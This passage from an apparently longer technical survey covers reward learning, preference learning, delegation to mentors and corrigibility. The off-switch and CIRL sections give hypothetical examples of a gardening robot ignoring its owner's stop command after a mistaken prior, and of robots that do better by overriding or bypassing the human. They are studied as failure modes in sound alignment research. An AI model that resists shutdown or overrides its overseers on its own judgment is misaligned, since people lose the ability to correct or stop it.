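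Metelli and colleagues prove that in the worst case any learner needs a number of samples of order

H³SA ε⁻² (S + log(1/δ)),

and that sampling every state, action and step equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. If the transition probabilities stay the same over time, H² replaces H³. The extra S in the brackets does not appear in the bound for ordinary reinforcement learning. An ordinary learner only has to predict values under one known reward. An IRL learner has to be accurate for every reward in the set at once, so it needs the entire next-state distribution, which takes samples in proportion to the number of states.

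As with ordinary reinforcement learning, the constants leave a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds. For a three-by-three grid with four moves, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the theorems imply that the hardest problem requires at least about 3,600 samples and that about 480 million are enough.

Nearly all of this effort goes into learning how the world works. An optimal expert takes only optimal actions, so the formula depends on whether the expert ever takes an action, not how often. The amount of data needed from the expert therefore does not grow as ε shrinks. If the expert always does the same thing in a given state, one observation per state and step is enough. If the expert is indifferent between two actions and takes one of them only 1% of the time, the learner needs about 300 observations of that state to have a 95% chance of seeing that action. A robot that already knows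 its map needs very little data from people to learn the set, but the set still includes rewards with a flower penalty of 2 and rewards with a penalty of 2,000.

Metelli and colleagues show that an obvious remedy, allowing only simpler rewards such as those that depend on the state and not on the action, can make the estimate unstable. Suppose the left of two doors leads to a garden 50.1% of the time and to a car park otherwise, while the right door leads to each half of the time. A person who picks the left door must like the garden at least as much as the car park. If the learner estimates the 50.1% as 49.9%, it concludes that the person likes the car park at least as much as the garden. When the true rewards are 1 for the garden and −1 for the car park, the nearest reward in the estimated set gives both places 0 and is wrong by 1 for each, however small the error in the probability. The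 unrestricted set avoids this only because it includes rewards for choosing the left door itself.

### When the agent must go and look

A robot usually cannot query any state it likes. AceIRL, an algorithm by Lindner and colleagues, has to reach a state before it can see what happens there and what the expert recommends. In their example, a person who prefers treasure to a carrot may still recommend the path to the carrot because the treasure is hard to reach. An agent that has not explored the paths can misread that advice as a preference for the carrot.

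The simple form of AceIRL computes a confidence width for each reward entry, which shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of visits. It then treats these widths as rewards and plans a policy that maximizes their total. It stops when the largest total achievable from the start is at most ε/4. The full version plans for the uncertainty that will remain after the next batch of runs, and it excludes policies that are already clearly worse than the best.

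The main bounds for IRL measure ε in different ways:

| Result | Access to states | What must be within ε | Order of samples, without logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metelli and colleagues, 2021 | Any, on demand | Optimal action values | SA (1 − γ)⁻⁴ ε⁻² |
| Lindner and colleagues, 2022 | By exploring | Values from the start | H⁵SA ε⁻² |
| Metelli and colleagues, 2023 | Any, on demand | Every reward entry | H³SA (S + log(1/δ)) ε⁻² |

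The last bound grows as S² when δ is not tiny. An error of ε in each reward entry can add up to an error of about Hε in value, so requiring accuracy ε in value multiplies the bound by H². This gives the same H⁵ dependence as AceIRL.

Exploring therefore requires no more samples than querying states on demand, in terms of worst-case order. But Lindner and colleagues found a large difference in their experiments. In an environment with four long paths, they counted the samples needed to bring regret below 0.4, on a scale where the worst policy scores 1. On average, uniform sampling with on-demand access took 1,900 samples, the full AceIRL 10,780, random exploration 17,840, and the simple version of AceIRL 24,180, although the simple version has the same worst-case bound as the full one. In a small gridworld, the full AceIRL did no better than random exploration.

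Other papers use recorded data instead of exploration. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) gives efficient algorithms for both recorded data and live interaction, with lower bounds showing that their sample counts are nearly optimal. If the recordings never include the outcomes of some actions, no amount of data can determine the set of compatible rewards. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) instead bounds this set with a subset and a superset.

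### Choosing one reward to act on

An accurate set does not guarantee an aligned robot. Some reward in the estimated set is close to the true one, but the robot has to act without knowing which. If it picks the zero reward, it may do anything. Metelli and colleagues list as an open question how the accuracy of the set relates to the accuracy of a single reward selected from it. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) calls the set "a mere theoretical tool", since no algorithm can output infinitely many rewards, and proposes grading incompatible rewards by how wrong they are. On the grid, we could grade a reward by how much return the person loses under it by taking the path. The loss is 0.01 with a flower penalty of 1.70 and 1.71 with a penalty of zero.

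If the environment stays the same, a robot can safely choose a reward under which every action the expert avoids has a strictly positive loss. Lindner and colleagues prove that the expert's policy is then the only optimal one. A robot that optimises this reward behaves exactly like the expert, so the robot has zero regret if the expert is optimal. However, it could get the same result by copying the expert directly.

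The reason to learn a reward is to use it in other environments, and demonstrations in several environments help with this. Suppose the same person crosses the flowers in a second grid, where the detour takes six moves. The detour is worth 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90, so the penalty can be at most 3.10. Together with the first demonstration, this puts the penalty between 1.71 and 3.10. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition under which demonstrations in two or more sufficiently different environments yield a reward that transfers to any transition probabilities. It also gives a PAC algorithm. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses which environment to see the expert in next. The paper's sample bound also covers transfer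 to any transition probabilities, and its rate does not depend on how many environments are available.

### Comparing two runs

Demonstrations say little about how bad the alternatives are. A learner can instead show a person two runs and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, assumes that the person prefers run τ₁ to run τ₀ with probability

exp R(τ₁) / (exp R(τ₀) + exp R(τ₁)),

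where R is the return of a run under the true reward. Dividing through by the numerator gives 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = R(τ₁) − R(τ₀), so only the difference in returns matters.

For the two deliveries on the first grid, with a flower penalty of 2, the path has return 7.29 and crossing has return 7, so d = 0.29 and people should choose the path 57% of the time. With a penalty of 1, they should choose it 33% of the time. A learner can reverse the calculation. If people choose the path in a fraction p of their answers, the estimated difference is log(p/(1 − p)), and adding 1.71 gives the flower penalty. Comparing the two runs therefore determines the size of the penalty, which the demonstration only showed to be above 1.71.

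However, the learner needs more data, because a single answer is nearly random. It needs about 1,600 answers to estimate this penalty to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

The model also measures rewards relative to how inconsistent people's choices are. If we multiplied all the rewards by ten, the model would predict that people choose the path 95% of the time. If a learner assumed that a careful person was as inconsistent as an average one, it would therefore infer that the careful person cares more about everything.

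### From answers to a policy

*Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization* (Kang and Oh, 2026) describes an approach by Zhan and colleagues that turns a fixed set of answers into a policy. The approach works for general models but is easiest to follow with a table. Suppose the robot already knows its map.

1. **Choose the queries.** The robot collects runs with a fixed reference policy μ, such as its current behaviour. It pairs them at random and asks a person which run in each pair is better.
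2. **Fit a reward.** It finds the reward table that makes the recorded answers most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.
3. **Build a confidence set.** It keeps every table that explains the answers almost as well as the best one. The margin must be wide enough that the true reward stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. **Choose the policy.** It scores each policy by its advantage over μ under the least favourable reward in the set, and follows the policy with the highest score.

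The last step uses an advantage over μ because the comparisons depend only on differences in reward between runs, so adding the same constant to every run's reward would explain the answers just as well. The policy μ scores zero, so the chosen policy scores at least zero. If the true reward is in the set, the robot therefore does at least as well as it would under μ.

The same reasoning bounds the regret. Write G(π, r) for the advantage of policy π over μ under reward r. Let π\* be the best policy, r\* the true reward, and r′ the reward in the set that is least favourable to π\*. The chosen policy's score is at least the score of π\*, G(π\*, r′), and its true advantage is at least its score. Its regret is therefore at most G(π\*, r\*) − G(π\*, r′). The answers only have to be good enough to judge the best policy accurately, because errors about bad policies do not loosen this bound.

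To turn this into a number of answers, Kang and Oh use a standard result about maximum likelihood. After M answers, the mean squared error in the estimated difference between two runs of μ is at most of order κ² log(N/δ)/M. Here N is the number of candidate reward tables and κ is one over the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. If π\* produces no run more than C times as often as μ does, the mean squared error on its runs is at most C times larger. The robot then has regret at most ε after a number of answers of order

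C κ² log(N/δ) ε⁻².

If each of the table's SA entries can take k values, then log N = SA log k, so the number of answers grows only linearly with the size of the table. The other two factors can be very large.

The factor C measures how well μ covers good behaviour. If μ picks moves at random on the grid, it produces the four-move path once in 4⁴ = 256 attempts, so C is 256. For a 20-move errand, C would be about a trillion. Kang and Oh report that Zhan and colleagues proved a lower bound showing that learning from fixed data requires this kind of coverage.

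The factor κ is about 5 if returns differ by at most 1, and about 22,000 if they differ by up to 10. People almost always agree about runs that far apart, so their answers are nearly the same whether the difference is 10 or 12. Because a catastrophe is far worse than any ordinary outcome, it is very hard to learn from comparisons exactly how bad it is.

### Choosing the questions

An agent that makes its own runs doesn't have to rely on μ. In 2023, Wang, Liu and Jin proposed reducing preference-based learning to ordinary reinforcement learning. The robot keeps one run fixed, say the path around the flowers, and asks people to compare new runs with it. The log-odds of their answers estimate each new run's return minus that of the fixed run. The subtracted return is the same every time, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. An ordinary learning algorithm can therefore use these estimates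 as rewards if it tolerates small errors.

With a reward table, the robot doesn't have to ask people about every training run, which would take far too long. A run's return is linear in the table's entries, so with 20 entries, at most 20 runs have linearly independent returns, and the robot can calculate the rest from those. If it picks those runs well, it can write every other run as a combination of them with coefficients between −1 and 1. An error of 0.01 in each of their returns then causes an error of at most 0.2 in the return of any run. The number of questions depends on the size of the table, so longer training doesn't require more.

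Recent work has also improved learning from recorded answers. Kang and Oh report that Pace and colleagues (2025) choose which recorded pairs to show people, which removes one of the coverage conditions from the bound. They also note that the worst-case search in step 4 is computationally infeasible for complex models. Their own 2025 algorithm avoided that search but needed on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples, so halving the error took 16 times as much data. Their 2026 algorithm restores the ε⁻² rate.

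The 2026 algorithm first fits a reward and the transition probabilities, then looks for action values f that agree with both. Any f implies a reward, which is f(s, a) minus the expected value of the best action in the next state. The algorithm picks the f whose implied reward gives the same reward differences between recorded runs as the fitted reward, and then takes the action with the highest f. The proof assumes that the candidates include the true reward, the true transition probabilities and the action values of every policy, all of which a complete table can represent.

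Kang and Oh call the mismatch between the two rewards the "value alignment loss". Here "value alignment" means agreement between a value function and a reward model, so an agent could have zero loss after learning from people with terrible values.

### Several values and several groups

The methods so far assume that everyone agrees and learn a single reward. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn a separate reward for each value, to represent what it means, and a set of weights for each person, to represent how much they care about each value. They learn both from demonstrations and comparisons.

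*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a whole society. It assumes that people nearly agree on what "safety" or "comfort" means but differ in their priorities, and that people with similar priorities form groups. For each pair of runs, a person says which is better for each value and which is better overall. The algorithm repeatedly assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall answers, then adjusts the value rewards and group weights to fit all the answers under the Bradley–Terry model. Meanwhile, it trains a policy for each group and asks people about runs from those policies.

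The experiments used simulated people in two finite environments, although neural networks represented the rewards. One environment was a burning building with 400 states, where firefighters weigh professionalism against doing whatever it takes to save lives. It had 15 simulated people with five sets of priorities. The algorithm usually found four groups, and it correctly predicted 96.8% of overall preferences on pairs it had not seen, compared with 92.2% for an earlier method. The other environment was the car from the previous section, with 28 people and 14 sets of priorities. The algorithm found four to six groups there and predicted 90.8% of preferences, compared with 89.0% for the earlier method.

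Predicting comparisons accurately did not guarantee good behaviour. A version that learned only from the initial answers, without asking about new runs, predicted 91.5% of the firefighters' preferences, but its policies were useless. Even with questions about new runs, only 47% of the group policies in the burning building exactly matched the best available trade-offs, though most came close.

The paper defines what a good description of a society is and measures how closely the algorithm approaches it, but does not prove that the algorithm will find the right groups, values or weights. It cites the earlier method for theoretical results on efficient trade-offs, but that method does not estimate particular people's priorities. The sample bounds for a single reward do not carry over directly, because they assume that the learner finds the best-fitting reward. An algorithm that alternates between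 grouping people and fitting weights can get stuck on a worse fit, so the paper's algorithm includes random changes to make this less likely.

As in the car example, weights that match a group's strict priorities on one map may not match them on another. When the groups disagree, the algorithm returns a policy for each, so someone still has to decide which one a shared robot should follow.

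## Deferring to a human who can advise, correct or stop the agent

An agent that has learned a set of possible rewards still has to choose one to act on, and it may be unsure what its actions will do. Some researchers propose that it leave part of the decision to people. A trusted mentor can keep it out of disasters while it learns. A person can also keep the power to stop or correct the agent, but then it is difficult to ensure that the agent never gains by resisting.

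### Two doors

Suppose the delivery robot stands in a corridor with two identical doors. It earns a reward of 0.5 on each step it stays there. One door leads to a room where it will earn 1 on every step from then on, and the other opens onto a lift shaft. If the robot falls into the shaft, it will never earn any reward again. The bottom of the shaft is a trap, which is a state from which the agent can never recover good performance.

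No learner can do well here on its own. Suppose the run lasts T steps and each door is equally likely to be the good one. A robot that waits k steps before opening a door collects 0.5k in the corridor. It learns nothing there about which door is good, so it collects 0.5(T − k) on average afterwards. Its average total is T/2, whether it stays in the corridor for the whole run or risks the shaft by opening either door. A robot that knew which door was good would collect T, so every learner has an average regret of T/2, and its regret per step stays at 1/2 however long the run.

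Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar pair of mirror-image environments to explain why most regret bounds exclude traps. Some bounds assume that the environment has no traps. Others assume that the agent is returned to the start at regular intervals, or judge it only against what is achievable from its current state. By the last standard, anything a robot does at the bottom of the shaft is optimal, because no action there is better than any other.

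The robot can solve the problem by asking someone who knows the building a single question. In a finite MDP, the first time the robot visits each state, it can ask a mentor what to do there, then repeat that answer on later visits. If the mentor always gives the same answer in the same state, the robot behaves exactly like the mentor and asks at most one question per state, so at most five on the six-cell grid. But it never becomes better than the mentor, and with a million states it may need to ask a million questions.

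### Delegating to an imperfect advisor

Kosoy's agent can improve on its mentor, whom she calls the advisor. On each round, the agent either acts itself or lets the advisor act and observes the advisor's choice. The agent knows the reward of every state but not the transition probabilities. It starts with N hypotheses, each specifying those probabilities and the advisor's behaviour.

The advisor can be quite bad at the task. Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if they never take an action that destroys long-run value and, in every state, have a probability above ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. An advisor who stays in the corridor 95% of the time and otherwise opens the good door is ε-sane for ε = 0.04. If every action is safe, an advisor who acts at random can be ε-sane, so an agent that always delegates might do no better than chance.

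The algorithm repeats three steps.

1. At the start of each interval, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the policy that is optimal under it.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still holds. If the advisor would never take this action in this state under one of them, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
3. It updates its beliefs on what it sees and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

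In the corridor, the agent has two hypotheses, one for each door that might be the good one. Whichever hypothesis it samples, the other implies that the advisor would never open the door that the sampled one favors. So the agent delegates, and after some hesitation the advisor opens the right door.

As long as the agent still holds the true hypothesis, it avoids traps, because it acts alone only when the advisor might have taken the same action, and the advisor never enters a trap. The agent loses this protection if it drops the true hypothesis by mistake, which happens with probability of order ηN.

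The agent also delegates rarely. It asks only when its hypotheses differ about the advisor, so on average it learns something from each answer. The entropy of its initial beliefs is ln N, and each delegation reduces the entropy by order ηε in expectation. The number of delegations is therefore at most of order ln N/(ηε).

Let the horizon be h = 1/(1 − γ). Kosoy lets η shrink as h^(−1/4). Total regret is then at most of order h^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows as h^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret per step falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations rises only tenfold.

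The number of hypotheses, N, matters much more, because the bound on regret per step is proportional to N^(3/2), up to a logarithmic factor. With 1,000 hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and Kosoy's unspecified constant set to 1, the bound is vacuous until the horizon exceeds about 10²⁰ steps. Her theorem shows that learning among traps is possible, but not that it is possible in a practical amount of time.

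An earlier version, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), also allows for corrupt states, in which the advisor and the reward signal are both no longer reliable. It requires that the advisor never lead the agent into one. Kosoy calls this requirement unrealistic for humans, because it assumes that the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe. It excludes the use she cares about most, an AI that prevents catastrophes people cannot prevent themselves.

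This theorem also covers non-ergodic MDPs, in which the agent cannot always get back to where it was. The computer scientist Michael Cohen objected in a comment that it seemed to cover only ergodic ones, because the proof discards every state the agent cannot reach from the start. In the example with two doors, however, the robot can reach both the good room and the shaft from the corridor, so the proof keeps both, although the robot can never climb out of the shaft. Cohen's later paper with Marcus Hutter describes Kosoy's 2019 bound as one for non-ergodic MDPs.

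### An agent that assumes the worst

That later paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, does not assume a finite MDP. Its agent has beliefs over a countable list of world-models, in each of which the next observation may depend on the entire past. At every step, the agent collects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β. It then scores each policy by its lowest value across these models. In the corridor, β = 0.95 keeps both possible buildings in the collected set. Each door has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent stays put.

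The agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and computes how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks the mentor for help when this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, let the good room be worth 1 and the corridor 0.5, and let the margin be drawn evenly between 0 and 2. When the agent draws a mentor who picks the right door, it then asks a quarter of the time. It therefore keeps asking occasionally until the mentor opens a door.

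Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking the mentor tends to zero and that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, but they give no rate for either result. The comparison with the mentor starts from the agent's current position, so an agent that had already fallen down the shaft would still satisfy it. A separate theorem is needed to show that the agent avoids the shaft.

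The proof of that theorem uses a neat construction. Take any event E that has never happened, such as the robot's falling down a shaft. For the true world there is a twin that behaves identically until E happens and then pays nothing ever after. No observation before E can tell the two apart, so the twin's probability remains a fixed fraction c of the true world's. If β is high enough to keep the twin on the list, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes E on its own is at most

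(1 − β)/(c w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world.

The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it, as long as a program within the agent's computational limits could recognise it. But the agent must be extremely pessimistic. If the true world has a prior probability of one in a million and its twin is a thousand times less likely, keeping the risk below 1% requires β = 0.99999999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor control the agent for a long initial period, which would raise the probability of the true world before the agent acts alone.

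The theorem applies equally to good events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing a new kind of accident will also avoid making a new kind of discovery, unless the mentor makes it first.

Cohen and Hutter's agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5. They prove that in the long run the agent takes the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

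### How many questions an agent needs

Neither agent has a useful bound on how many questions it asks in a world where states rarely recur. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) addresses this case. It describes each situation by n numbers and assumes local generalisation, which means that if the agent in situation x takes the action the mentor would take in situation x′, instead of the one the mentor would take in x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

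They first prove that this assumption alone is not enough. In their example, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into f equal sections, each with its own safe action. The other action lowers the chance of survival by L/(2f) in the middle of the section and by nothing at the edges, so by L/(4f) on average. The human's answer in one section doesn't help the agent in any other.

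If L = 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a run of a million steps with about 31,600 sections, it never asks about 97% of the sections, and it guesses wrong half the time in those. Its chance of surviving the run is about 2%, although the mentor would certainly survive. In general, if the number of questions grows more slowly than the run, we can choose f to grow at a rate in between, and the agent's chance of survival tends to zero.

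The agent can do much better when the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough for ordinary online learning, where mistakes are harmless. Plaut and colleagues use a standard prediction algorithm that learns the mentor's choices from occasional random questions. Before the agent follows a prediction, it looks for the nearest earlier situation in which it asked and the mentor chose that same action. If that situation is further away than some distance d, the agent asks again. A wrong prediction therefore adds at most Ld to the risk, so the total risk is at most Ld times the number of wrong predictions. With the right choice of d, the total shrinks to zero as the planned run gets longer.

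Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards in an MDP with irreversible actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* shows that it can, even with infinitely many states. Suppose the agent's departures from the mentor's choices change the probability of where it ends up by at most ρ over the whole run. Its expected reward on each step then falls by at most about ρ, so its regret over T steps is at most about Tρ. Since ρ tends to zero as T grows, regret grows more slowly than T.

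Here regret means the reward lost relative to the mentor. The agent never looks at the rewards, so a single run satisfies the bound for every reward function, as long as the mentor's policy and the world's transitions generalise locally. Such an agent needs no theory of what people want, but it adopts the mentor's mistakes along with the mentor's values.

| Result | Environment | Guarantee | Growth in questions |
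| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kosoy, 2019 | Finite MDPs, finitely many hypotheses | Close to optimal | h^(1/4) for horizon h |
| Cohen and Hutter, 2020 | Countably many world-models | At least the mentor's level in the limit; rarely causes new events | Probability of asking tends to 0, no rate |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | n-dimensional inputs, no rewards to plan for | Risk beyond the mentor's tends to 0 | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
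| *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, 2025 | MDPs with infinitely many states | Regret relative to the mentor grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

The last two rows omit logarithms and constants. When n = 1, the 2025 agent asks on the order of 32,000 questions in a million steps. When n = 10, it asks about 534,000, which is a question on more than half of its steps. The run would have to last 10⁴⁴ steps for that share to fall to 1%. The agent asks so often because it takes a huge number of examples to have one near every point in a ten-dimensional space. The paper suggests that starting the agent with recorded data would help a good deal.

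The agent also has to measure the distance between states without error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. If the robot's camera represents a safe door and a fatal one by almost the same numbers, L has to be enormous, and the robot could die by applying the mentor's advice about one door to the other.

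### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that doesn't know its goal, whereas a mentor helps an agent that doesn't know its environment. The model, now usually called an assistance game, has states, separate action sets for the human and the robot, transition probabilities that depend on both players' actions, a discount factor, and a reward r(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Both players receive this reward, but only the human knows the parameter θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it by watching what the human does.

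On the six-cell grid, θ could be the penalty for stepping on the flowers. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches a person who walks to the door as if alone. In an assistance game, the person knows that the robot is learning and may choose actions that teach it, such as taking a wider detour around the bed than necessary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such teaching can be better for both players than a demonstration that would be optimal if the person were alone. They also show that an optimal pair of strategies solves a planning problem for one imaginary coordinator, in which the robot's belief about θ summarises everything it has learned.

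### When an uncertain robot accepts an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game*, a second 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uses a very small assistance game to study shutdown. A gardening robot is about to pull up a plant. It can do so at once, which is worth U to its owner, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce its plan and wait for the owner to let it continue or switch it off.

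Suppose the owner knows U and always chooses correctly. Write G for the expected benefit, which is the average of U with harmful outcomes counted as zero, and B for the expected harm, which is the average of −U with beneficial outcomes counted as zero. Then

- acting at once is worth G − B,
- switching off is worth 0,
- waiting is worth G, because the owner stops the robot exactly when U is negative.

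Waiting is better than acting by B and better than switching off by G. So the robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. For example, suppose the plant is a weed with probability 0.8 and a rare flower with probability 0.2, and removing it is worth 1 if it is a weed and −3 if it is a flower. Then G = 0.8 and B = 0.6, so acting is worth 0.2 and waiting is worth 0.8.

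Now suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth (1 − e)G − eB. When acting is better than switching off, the robot prefers to wait only if

e < B/(G + B).

For the robot above, the limit is 0.6/1.4, or 43%. If it is instead 99% sure the plant is a weed, then G = 0.99 and B = 0.03, and the limit falls to 2.9%. With an owner who errs 5% of the time, the robot defers in the first case but prefers to act without asking in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a smoother model of human error and also find that the robot's incentive to defer depends on how uncertain it is relative to how reliable it thinks the person is.

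If the confident robot is right, its owner is better off not being asked. The argument for the off switch therefore depends on the robot being uncertain whenever it might be wrong.

### A robot that is sure and mistaken

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows how a robot's deference to humans can fail. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In Carey's scenarios, the robot can obey or ignore a shutdown command, and a programmer's mistake in the robot's prior or in its list of possible reward functions removes its reason to obey.

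Suppose the gardening robot knows that its owner gives the wrong command 5% of the time, and the owner tells it to stop. With the original prior, the probability of a rare flower rises from 20% to 0.19/0.23, or about 83%, and the robot stops. But suppose the programmers forgot about rare flowers, so their prior probability is zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the probability stays at zero no matter how many times the owner tells the robot to stop. The robot concludes that its owner has made a mistake and pulls up the flower.

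One response is to give every possible reward function some probability. This is feasible in a tabular problem because a prior can cover every table of rewards on the listed states and actions. It doesn't help if the designers left out a state, like the gas pipe under the path, or if the robot's model of the human is wrong. For example, a robot that believes its owner presses the button at random learns nothing about the rewards from a press, even with a perfect prior.

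In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) agree that a robot with the right model can serve an imperfect person better by sometimes disobeying. They study how a robot could notice that its model is wrong, and recommend that it err on the side of obedience. Carey would rather have obedience depend on something much smaller than the whole prior, such as a single verified module that makes the robot follow shutdown commands.

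*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that even with a correct prior and a rational owner, a robot may still do better by not deferring when it can see things the owner can't. Suppose the robot can identify the plant but the owner cannot, and the robot has no way to tell her. If it always waits, she lets it continue every time, because pulling up the plant is worth 0.2 on average. If it pulls up weeds and switches itself off at rare flowers, the average is 0.8. The best joint strategy therefore never leaves the decision to the owner, and requiring the robot to always defer would lose some of that value.

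### Interruptions and what the agent learns from them

Stopping a robot also changes the experience it learns from. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. When it rains, a person brings the robot in. The robot may then learn to prefer indoor work, which nobody intended.

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary takeover of the robot's choices. In some states, with some probability, a separate safe policy picks the action. They call a learner safely interruptible if it still converges to the behaviour that would be optimal without interruptions.

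Suppose sorting boxes is worth 6. Going outside gives no immediate reward, but from there the robot can load a box for 10 or go back in for 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and a person makes the robot go back in half the time. The Q-learning update uses the largest entry in the next state's row of the Q-table, whatever the robot does next. The interruptions affect only the entry for going back in, which is correctly 0, and the entry for loading stays at 10. Going outside is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than sorting, so the robot still learns to go outside.

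Sarsa is a similar algorithm that updates towards the action the robot really takes next, a′:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)].

Half the time a′ is the forced return, so the value of going outside settles at 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by replacing a′ in the update with the action the robot would have chosen by itself, which brings the value back to 9.

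Q-learning must still try every action infinitely often, so the interruptions cannot block exploration completely, but their probability can approach 1. Suppose on the nth visit to a state the robot explores with probability 1/√n, and the person leaves it alone with probability 1/√n. The robot then explores without interruption with probability 1/n. These probabilities sum to infinity, which is enough for convergence.

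The result depends on how the robot records an interruption. Suppose it tries to load a box, the person carries the robot inside, and the action is logged as "load" with a reward of 0. The Q-table entry for loading then falls to 5 and going outside is worth only 4.5, so Q-learning also learns to stay in. To avoid this, an engineer has to log the takeover as a different action or leave it out of the data.

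A safely interruptible robot also has no reason to keep the button working. It values its options as if it will never be interrupted, so it has no incentive to break the button or to avoid breaking it by accident.

### Putting obedience first

Holtman (2019, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*) calls an agent corrigible if it does not resist when authorised people change its goals or constraints. Holtman constructs a safety layer that makes a utility-maximising agent corrigible, however capable it is, and proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes. In a hostile universe, some force may be strong enough to break the layer. Unlike the interrupted Q-learner, an agent with this layer has an incentive to protect the layer's key parts.

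Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, works in the game with unequal information that Garber and colleagues introduced. The agent has five separate objectives, in strict order of priority:

1. Defer to the human's decision.
2. Keep the off switch within the human's reach.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid large or irreversible side effects, compared with doing nothing.
5. Do the task.

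The order is lexicographic, as in the reward designs discussed earlier, and large gaps between the objectives' weights enforce it. Suppose each objective is scored from 0 to 1 and any violation lowers that score by at least 0.1. Weights of 14,641, 1,331, 121, 11 and 1 then preserve the order. Violating the fourth objective lowers the weighted total by at least 1.1, while the task, which has weight 1, can add at most 1. Violating any higher objective also lowers the total by more than all the objectives below it can add together.

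Nayebi proves that in a single round, an agent that maximises this sum exactly is corrigible, however irrational the human is. The confident gardening robot shows how this differs from the off-switch game. If its owner errs 5% of the time, the robot expects 0.96 from acting at once and about 0.94 from waiting. Nayebi's agent accepts the small loss and waits, where an ordinary assistant would act.

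A second theorem covers many rounds and any successor agents that the agent creates. Even if each objective is learned with a mean squared error of ε and the agent's planning is ε short of optimal, the theorem bounds the probability of breaking any of the safety requirements and guarantees that the agent still brings people a net benefit. According to Nayebi, the remaining problem is to learn the objectives accurately, which is ordinary machine learning.

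A small average error still allows large errors in rare situations. If the mean squared error is 0.0001, an error of 0.05 or more, half the size of the smallest violation above, can occur in up to 0.0001/0.0025 = 4% of situations. The average is also taken over situations like those in the training data, which are unlikely to include many emergencies where the agent has to obey a stop command.

Small errors cause another problem under strict priority. With a weight of 14,641, an error of 0.0001 in the deference score counts for more than the entire task. If two equally deferential actions have slightly different learned scores, the agent chooses between them based on noise. Nayebi's safety objectives are meant to avoid this because they are tests of the next step rather than forecasts of the distant future. For example, the robot either waited for an answer or didn't, so actions can tie exactly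 and leave the choice to the task objective. This works well for tests that a programmer can write down, but learned estimates of truthfulness or side effects will almost never tie exactly.

The construction also requires a lot of human attention, because the agent satisfies its first objective by waiting for a decision on each action it proposes. A person who has to approve thousands of actions may well stop reading them. The agents that learn from mentors are designed to ask less and less often, but Nayebi's theorems don't guarantee that requests will become less frequent.

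The guarantee covers only the agent as built. Nayebi proves that if an attacker can change the agent's program, no general procedure can decide whether the altered agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. An efficient randomised check is possible over a limited number of steps. A fixed policy in a finite MDP is easier to check, even with no limit on steps, because we can list every state the policy can reach and check what it does there.

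## Restricting behaviour with constraints and shields

A designer who cannot write down everything people want may still be able to name a few things the agent must not do. Some researchers therefore restrict the agent's actions instead of changing its goals. They argue that it is easier to guarantee that an agent stays within stated limits than that it has the right goals, because a proof about limits can hold whatever reward the agent pursues.

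### A limit on expected cost

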